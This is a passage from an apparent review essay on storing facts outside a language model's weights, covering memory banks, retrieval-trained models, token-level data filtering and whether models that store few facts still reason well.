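This is the cleanest separation among these designs, but it separates wording rather than facts. Ilse Marran's birthplace might appear in a concert review, an obituary and an encyclopaedia, each with its own identifier. The shared neurons would be trained on the fact repeatedly and could learn it like any other pattern. Ghosal and colleagues suggest labelling texts by topic instead, but have not tried it. The method also needs reliable identifiers, since it tolerated errors in 10 percent of them but worked much less well with errors in half.

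### Larger memories for small models

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) at Apple built a memory organised by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones three times over, ending with 65,536 narrow groups. A group can have its own block of extra feed-forward weights. When a question arrives, the software finds the groups whose documents are most similar to the question and attaches their blocks to a small main network.

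The main results use blocks from the three broader levels. A network with 160 million weights fetches 18 million more for each question, out of a bank of 4.6 billion. To check that any improvement came from choosing the right blocks, Pouransari and colleagues also trained one generic block of the same size that served every question. The scores are averages over seven tests that call for specific knowledge:

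| Main network | Bank | Before adding memory | With the generic block | With fetched blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 21.1 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from fetching the right blocks, which helped most with rare facts. The largest network's accuracy rose from 17 to 83 percent on the atomic numbers of the elements mentioned least often in the training text. A likely reason is that a block changes only when the training text is on its topic, so text about football can't overwrite a block's facts about chemistry. Kaplan and colleagues found this kind of interference in fine-tuning, and the design prevents much of it here.

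Pouransari and colleagues also blocked the one-sixteenth of the bank that best matched the questions about elements, and the 410-million-weight model's accuracy fell from 70 to 20 percent. This is stronger evidence of where the facts are stored than switching off all of Engram, because the network could still use most of the bank. But the test covered only one kind of fact in a small model, and they left improvements in the main network's reasoning to later work.

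A memory can also be a complete second language model. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, searched a corpus of 207 billion tokens for passages similar to each training passage and recorded which tokens came next. They trained the memory model to reproduce those records as well as to predict the actual next token, so it needs no search when in use. The software runs it beside an unchanged base model and mixes their predictions:

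p = (1 − α) · p_base + α · p_memory

where α sets the memory's share. If the base model gives Trieste 10 percent and Oslo 40, and the memory gives them 80 and 5, equal shares put Trieste ahead by 45 percent to 22.5.

Wei and colleagues trained memories with up to 6.9 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. Adding the largest memory to Pythia-410M, which has 410 million weights, raised its average score on 17 tests from 29.86 to 37.34. The combined model has 39 percent fewer weights than Pythia-12B, which scored 37.24.

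The memory has general capability as well as facts, because it began as a copy of Pythia-6.9B and was then trained further. Pythia-6.9B scores 36.30 by itself, so most of the combined score could come from the memory. The base model also keeps whatever facts it had. A fairer test of the method compared the memory with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same biology text with the same amount of computation. Mixing in the ordinary model raised a Qwen model's score on biology tasks from 5.4 to 13.0, while mixing in the memory raised it to 23.2. On law, the memory's advantage was under 2 points.

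The effect on false statements was mixed. With memories the same size as the base model, scores on HaluEval, a test of recognising hallucinations, rose by 1 to 4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell slightly at all three sizes.

### When a memory gets in the way

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) attached Engram-style memories to two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. They first recorded where each model failed without the memory, counting as a failure any wrong answer, faulty step, or change of answer between attempts.

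The memory improved scores by about 2 points on biology problems where the answers were unstable, but lowered them by about 4 points on unstable chemistry problems. It raised scores by 4.7 points on chemistry problems with faulty steps. Bi and colleagues suggest that a lookup can supply a missing association, but can also give a model a misleading shortcut when it would have reasoned correctly without it.

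The best place for the memory also varied. In Qwen2.5-7B, late layers worked best for correcting errors in laboratory protocols, and middle layers worked best for answering questions about them. For putting the steps in order, the model did best with no memory.

Bi and colleagues therefore built a router, a set of rules for each task that determines from the question whether to use the memory, in which layers, and how strongly. It did better than a router that switched the memory on at random equally often. But for chemistry they showed this comparison only on the two tasks where their router had the largest advantage. Many gains over the best fixed arrangement were no larger than the variation between runs. On one chemistry test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63 percent without the memory, 56 percent with it, and 57 percent with the router.

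These memories were added to networks already trained without them, so the harm may be greater than in a model trained with Engram from the start. Still, the results suggest that the memory does not simply supply facts and leave reasoning untouched. The memory's output is added to the same internal vectors that the network uses for reasoning.

### How much knowledge stays in the main network

The best evidence comes from released models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network and 196 billion in Engram tables, according to DeepSeek (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about 51 billion in a similar memory. Chen and colleagues set every row of these tables to zero and tested both models on factual questions and on CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions:

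| Test | DeepSeek, with memory | DeepSeek, without | Qwen, with memory | Qwen, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| CMMLU | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The DeepSeek model lost 70 percent of its score on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, but only 17 percent on TriviaQA, so its main network evidently stores a lot of common knowledge. The smaller Engram model lost 71 percent on TriviaQA in the test by Cheng and colleagues. Tables make up a similar share of the weights in both models, so the difference may be because the DeepSeek model's main network is much larger and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 262 billion.

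Without its memory tables, the DeepSeek model still wrote well-formed answers, but the facts in them were wrong. It hallucinated more because it had not been trained to detect that the tables were missing.

A gentler test supports the view that the tables mainly hold rare facts. Chen and colleagues compressed the DeepSeek tables to about one bit per number. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the quarter of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia visits and by 1.5 points for the quarter with the most. In one case, the model correctly answered that Anthony Burgess wrote *The Pianoplayers*, but after compression it named Ellen Gilchrist. The gate is small at common words such as "The" and largest at the title, so the model relies most on the tables at the rare name. Accuracy did not fall when only the gates used the compressed tables, so the loss came from the contents of the rows. For language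 at least, this answers the doubt that the image experiment raised.

Facts are much less clearly separated from the rest of the network in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model kept two-thirds of its PopQA score without the memory, and compression most hurt its answers about the second-rarest quarter of subjects.

The topic memories gave a similar result. When the Apple researchers replaced the fetched blocks with the generic one, their networks still scored slightly higher on specific knowledge than before they had any memory. The bank had added facts without removing any from the main network. Some of those tests also measure common sense, so the scores overstate how many facts the network held. One early result suggests that a memory does free some room in the main network. With the generic block, the 410-million-weight network scored 55.5 percent on common-knowledge tests, compared with 53.2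 percent for an ordinary network with the same total training.

None of these designs stops the main network from learning facts, because learning a fact that appears in thousands of texts lowers the loss wherever the fact is stored. A separate memory mostly holds facts that the main network would otherwise learn badly or forget. To keep most facts out of the main network, developers would also have to remove them from the training text or not reward the network for predicting them.

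## Do models that store few facts reason less well?

Small models that look facts up do about as well as ordinary models of the same size on simple tests of language and common sense. Other small models do well at mathematics after training on relatively little text. But there seem to be no published tests of hard reasoning in models known to store few facts.

### Leaving facts out of the loss

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues trained models with a loss that excludes the facts marked in the text. They now call these models limited memory language models, or LMLMs. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on these examples marked the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens.

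Each marked fact has a subject, a relation and a value. If a sentence says that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio on 15 August 1769, the place and the date go into a store outside the model. The model should still learn that people have a birthplace and a date of birth. The finished store held 54.6 million facts.

The training text then includes the lookups. A sentence about Ilse Marran would begin "Ilse Marran was born in", followed by a request for her birthplace, the fetched value "Trieste", and the original word "Trieste". Training uses the usual next-token loss but leaves out the tokens of fetched values, so the model learns to write the request without learning to predict what the store will return. The model can then predict the original word by copying the fetched value, so the loss on that word is low and gradient descent changes the weights very little. When the finished model runs,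 software pauses it after each request, finds the closest entry in the store and inserts the value.

The largest of these models, with 382 million weights, scored 31.9 on FactScore, which measures the percentage of statements in short biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0. Zhao and colleagues also point out that their model came close to Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0, but Llama 2 had no store and had to rely on its weights. On five tests of general language understanding, the LMLMs did about as well as their ordinary counterparts.

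### A store the model searches with its own vectors

Many facts don't fit the pattern of subject, relation and value. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, let any short stretch of text count as a fact. When their model needs one, it produces a special marker, and the software uses the model's internal vector at that point as the search key. To make these vectors useful, a small model wrote a question for every marked fact, and training added a second loss:

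ℓ = −log [ exp(f · q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f · qₖ/τ) ]

Here f is the vector at the marker, q is the vector for the matching question, and the sum runs over all the questions in the batch. The formula is a softmax with a temperature, τ, of 0.07, which magnifies small differences between scores. If f · q is 0.9 and the only other question scores 0.7, the right question gets a probability of 95 percent. A second term does the same in the other direction, from questions to facts.

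The table compares two models with 360 million weights that learned from the same 90 billion tokens of web text. In the second column, the ordinary model also received four Wikipedia passages with each question:

| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary, with passages | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 18.6% | 42.5% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA, rare subjects only | 18.9% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
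| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5% | 86.4% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The second and third columns make the fairest comparison, because both models can consult something outside their weights. Co-LMLM does better on rare subjects and hard questions, while the ordinary model with passages does better on the other two tests. Feldman and colleagues note that Co-LMLM's score on SimpleQA Verified is similar to GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The GPT-4o mini and Claude scores measure recall from the weights, so this result is only weak evidence of how the models would compare if all of them could search.

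The last column roughly indicates how many facts remain in the weights. With the store off, Co-LMLM scores half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA. On PopQA the two models score about the same, presumably because a model this small learns few rare facts anyway. Co-LMLM's main network has therefore lost much of its common knowledge, whereas Engram's main network kept most of its own. As with Engram, though, the model never trained without its store, so some of the missing facts may still be in the weights but unreachable.

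Common facts are also hard to keep out completely. When Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the marking of 25 Wikipedia articles, it found that 19 of 723 facts were unmarked. If such misses are random, a fact that appears in 10,000 texts would still be included in the loss about 260 times, which may be enough for the network to learn it.

Losing these facts did not noticeably harm the model's general ability, as far as these tests can measure it. Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 percent on five general tests, compared with 55.0 for the ordinary model. It trailed most on school science questions, scoring 66.1 percent to the ordinary model's 68.4. When both models trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored 40.6 and the ordinary model 41.8.

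But these tests are easy, and a model with 360 million weights has little reasoning ability to lose. A typical question involves choosing the most likely end to a description or the sensible way to do a household task. The Wikipedia models scored only about ten points above the 30.7 percent average expected from guessing. The tests can show that a model still understands ordinary sentences after its facts are moved elsewhere, but none of them requires mathematics or a long argument.

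### Searching from the first stage of training

In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with up to 3.3 billion weights, to search the web. A small annotating model inserted search queries into ordinary text wherever a result might help predict what came next. The search results, which came from an index of 134 million web documents, didn't count toward the loss. Unlike an LMLM's store, a search may return text that doesn't contain the fact, and then the loss still trains the model to predict the fact from its weights.

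For each search-trained model, the researchers trained an ordinary one with about the same amount of computation. The table gives the results for the largest pair, averaged over eight sets of factual questions and eight general tests. With search on, each model could make one search per question:

| Stage and test | Ordinary | Search-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained, questions with search | 23.9% | 32.0% |
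| Pretrained, questions without search | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Pretrained, general tests | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned on searches, questions with search | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned on searches, questions without search | 15.4% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuned on searches, general tests | 53.8% | 53.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the search-trained model answered almost as many questions from its weights as the ordinary model. It had evidently learned most of the same facts, so its general scores don't show how a model with few facts would perform.

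After fine-tuning on conversations that included many searches, the search-trained model's score without search dropped to 5 percent. The fine-tuning was short, and the ordinary model lost only about a point from the same process. The facts may therefore still be in the weights of the search-trained model, which has learned to rely on a search result before answering. The test format also changed between the two stages, which could explain part of the drop.

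The advantage with search also disappeared after fine-tuning in this comparison. When the models could search twice on multi-step questions and another model graded the answers, the search-trained model led 39.4 percent to 36.9 percent.

Ponkshe and colleagues emphasise a comparison with SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights that used about 6,700 times as much computation in pretraining. Their model, with 400 million weights, averaged 24.8 percent on the factual questions when it could search, slightly more than SmolLM3 averaged without search. The small model scored 8.8 percent when it could not search.

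The loss of 2.5 points on the general tests before fine-tuning is larger than the margin of error, but it probably has more to do with the amount of text than with missing facts. Search results used up part of the training budget, so the model with search was trained on 64 billion tokens of ordinary text, compared with 100 billion for the ordinary model. A version with at most two searches per document scored 55.9 percent, practically the same as the ordinary model. Some of the tests were also too hard to be informative. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score about 20 percent, every pretrained model in the comparison scored between 18 and 21 percent.

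### Good mathematics from little text

Another way to get a model with few facts is to train it on much less text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a model with a billion weights on 60 billion tokens, 40 billion of them distinct. The training took 46 hours and cost about $1,500.

The model trained only on instructions paired with responses, not on ordinary web pages or books, and the loss covered only the responses. Its network has a fast module and a slow one. For each token, it runs the fast module three times, then the slow one once, and repeats the cycle. It therefore uses about four times the computation per token that is typical for its number of weights.

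| Model | Weights | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 84.5% | 56.2% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary transformer, same material | 1 billion | 170 billion | 75.1% | 48.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 53.0% | 34.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 77.7% | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5% | 40.0% | 65.8% |

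HRM-Text scores highest on both mathematics tests but below two of the larger models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues conclude that a compact model can learn to reason without memorising as many facts as models trained on trillions of tokens. They suggest combining such a model with an outside store of facts, much as in the "cognitive core" proposal.

Much of the result comes from the training material rather than the new network. An ordinary transformer trained on the same material in the same way roughly matched Olmo 3 on GSM8K and beat it on MATH. The material included many mathematics problems with worked answers, much of it synthetic. Wang and colleagues checked whether copies of test questions in the training data had inflated the scores, and found little sign that they had. Their check doesn't measure how much the model gained from training on similar questions.

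It is also unclear how few facts HRM-Text stores. MMLU is the only broad test of knowledge in the main comparison, and it mixes facts with reasoning. A closed-book test such as PopQA would help settle this. We would expect the model to do badly on rare subjects because it was trained on only 60 billion tokens.

### Small models that specialise in reasoning

Recent small models trained for mathematics and programming show a similar gap. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which does well in mathematics but scores 20 to 40 points below leading models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that the model's successor, which has 3 billion weights, reaches the top tier on many tasks with checkable answers. It still trails the largest models on the hardest part of GPQA, where it scores 70.2 percent, or 72.9 percent with extra computation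 at answer time.

Both reports attribute the gap to knowledge, which small models have less room to store. This is plausible, but GPQA questions also require reasoning, so the score doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each. A small model can also store many facts. At the two bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 3 billion weights could hold the attributes of about 126 million of their invented people. VibeThinker-3B is therefore good evidence that a small network can reason well, but weaker evidence that it can do so without stored facts.

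Skill at mathematics may also be less general in small models. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to set each in a realistic scenario. On the 2024 problems, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, fell from 62.5 to 34.2 percent, while the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 80.4 to 60.4 percent. Other small mathematics models also lost a larger share of their scores than Phi-4-reasoning-plus did.

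This comes closest to testing reasoning in an unfamiliar setting. The small models may lack everyday knowledge that would help them understand a scenario, or they may be worse at extracting a problem from a longer text. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the relevant background to the prompt and seeing whether the small models catch up.

### Leaving out one subject

If reasoning depends on knowing a broad range of facts, removing a whole subject from the training text should make a model worse at other subjects too. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text, using a classifier to find the medical tokens to filter out.

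They filtered individual tokens in two ways. In one, the model could still read the medical words, but they were left out of the training loss. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. They also tried removing whole documents, but for the same drop in medical ability, this harmm​ed the model's knowledge of biology more, because useful sentences were removed along with the medical ones.

Replacing the tokens worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The effect also grew with model size, so the general ability that larger models gain from other text didn't make up for the missing medical content.

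After fine-tuning, the filtered models with 1.8 billion weights did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on the biology, other science or non-science parts of MMLU. On common health questions, the token-filtered models were about a tenth as likely as unfiltered models to answer correctly, but they followed ordinary instructions nearly as well.

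This is good evidence that a model can do without one subject and keep the others. But the filter removed the worked reasoning in medical texts along with the facts, so the result doesn't show that the two can be separated. A model could fail a question about a patient because it lacks facts about a drug, or because it was never trained on examples of working through a diagnosis. An open-book medical exam would help distinguish these causes.

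The result may also depend on the subject. Few questions in law or physics require medical knowledge, but removing arithmetic or common English words would probably hurt performance much more widely. And the models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford could use the exams only on their largest models, because the smaller ones scored too low to show a difference, even without filtering.

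### Do facts and skills make different demands?

If facts need many weights while skills mainly need practice, a small network trained for a long time could reason well and know little. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this idea by dividing a fixed amount of computation in different ways. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

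B ≈ 6pt

where p is the number of weights and t the number of training tokens. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million weights on 5 billion.

The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine compute budgets to find the best way to divide each budget between weights and training text for each kind of task. The best division for factual questions used more weights and less text than the best division for programming. The original training mix contained about three times as much factual text as code, which could have caused the difference, so they raised the share of code from about 11 to more than 80 percent in steps at the smallest budget. At equal shares of relevant text, the best model for factual questions still had more weights than the best model for programming.

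Roberts and colleagues suggest that code is easier to compress because the same rules apply in many programs, whereas a model has to memorise each fact. This supports the idea of a small core, but the difference is one of degree, since the best model size for programming also rose with the share of code in the training data. Programming is also an imperfect measure of general reasoning, because it requires knowing many function names and the rules of each language.

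*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that one demonstration of a procedure can influence the answers to many problems, so a developer could keep the demonstrations and drop many of the other documents. The demonstrations would still contain some facts. For example, a worked chemistry problem has to name real substances and use their properties.

Methods for solving problems don't have to be stored in the weights either. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a store of 32 million short procedures. They took worked solutions from reasoning models, split each into smaller questions, and had a model summarise how to solve each question. When one of their test models begins a problem, it writes a search query in its thinking, and the software inserts a matching procedure there.

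The researchers tested three open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. At the larger of their two main computing budgets, retrieved procedures improved accuracy by an average of 19.5 percent over the same models without retrieval. Part of that gain came from generating many solutions and keeping the most promising. Compared with models that did this without retrieval, the gain was 8.9 percent.

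Ordinary documents helped these reasoning models little and sometimes made them worse, so missing facts don't seem to be the main obstacle on such problems. But the procedures did help, which makes a store of "facts" harder to define, because some of what most people would call skill can be stored too. The model still needs enough skill in its weights to recognise which procedure fits and to carry it out.

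### Do these models invent less?

With the store available, these models invent less but still invent a lot. Co-LMLM's FactScore of 33.3 is almost three times the ordinary model's, but about two-thirds of the statements in its biographies lack support.

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the model's answers on PopQA, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of these cases the model looked something up at the right point but got the wrong entry, in 12 it never looked up the fact it needed, and in one it had the right answer but didn't use it. Some of the wrong entries came from ambiguous questions. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Others were plain mistakes. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, the model retrieved entries about a cinematographer and a photography magazine,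 then described the magazine.

Making the model look something up before every answer only partly solves the problem. On the full set of 1,399 questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right answers wrong.

When the store has no entry for someone like Pavel Dorn, the search either returns somebody else's details or finds nothing similar enough. Software can detect an empty result more easily than a failure of recall inside the network, and could then make the model abstain. Co-LMLM instead continues from its weights, as an ordinary model would, which lets it answer some questions that the store doesn't cover but also lets it guess.

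With the store switched off completely, the model answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly than the ordinary model did, but its biographies scored slightly higher, at 16.2 against 11.9. The biographies may have scored higher because they contained vaguer statements, which are easier to support.

A wrong store is more dangerous for a model that has learned to trust it. Ponkshe and colleagues took 1,000 facts and changed the retrieved evidence to support a false value, for example that Albert Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879. They measured how much more probability each fine-tuned model with 3.3 billion weights gave to one value than to the other:

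| Evidence in the prompt | Ordinary | Search-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | True value 1.5 times as likely | True value 1.3 times as likely |
| Correct | True value 1.6 times as likely | True value 2.2 times as likely |
| False | False value 1.8 times as likely | False value 2.5 times as likely |

The search-trained model follows the evidence more closely, whether the evidence is right or wrong. A developer would want this if the store is more reliable than the weights. It makes corrections easy, because changing an entry in the store changes the answer, but it also lets errors in the store pass straight into the answers.

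A model with search also does not learn to question what it is asked. The search-trained model and the ordinary one both nearly always failed on questions with a false premise, such as one about an event that never happened. The search-trained model was right 3.2 percent of the time with search on, and the ordinary one 5.6 percent, a difference too small to matter.

A model with little knowledge of a subject can be trained to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and those that had learned from text with the medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse better than the unfiltered ones. A model with an outside store has a harder task than refusing a whole subject, because it must answer when the store has the fact and abstain when it doesn't.
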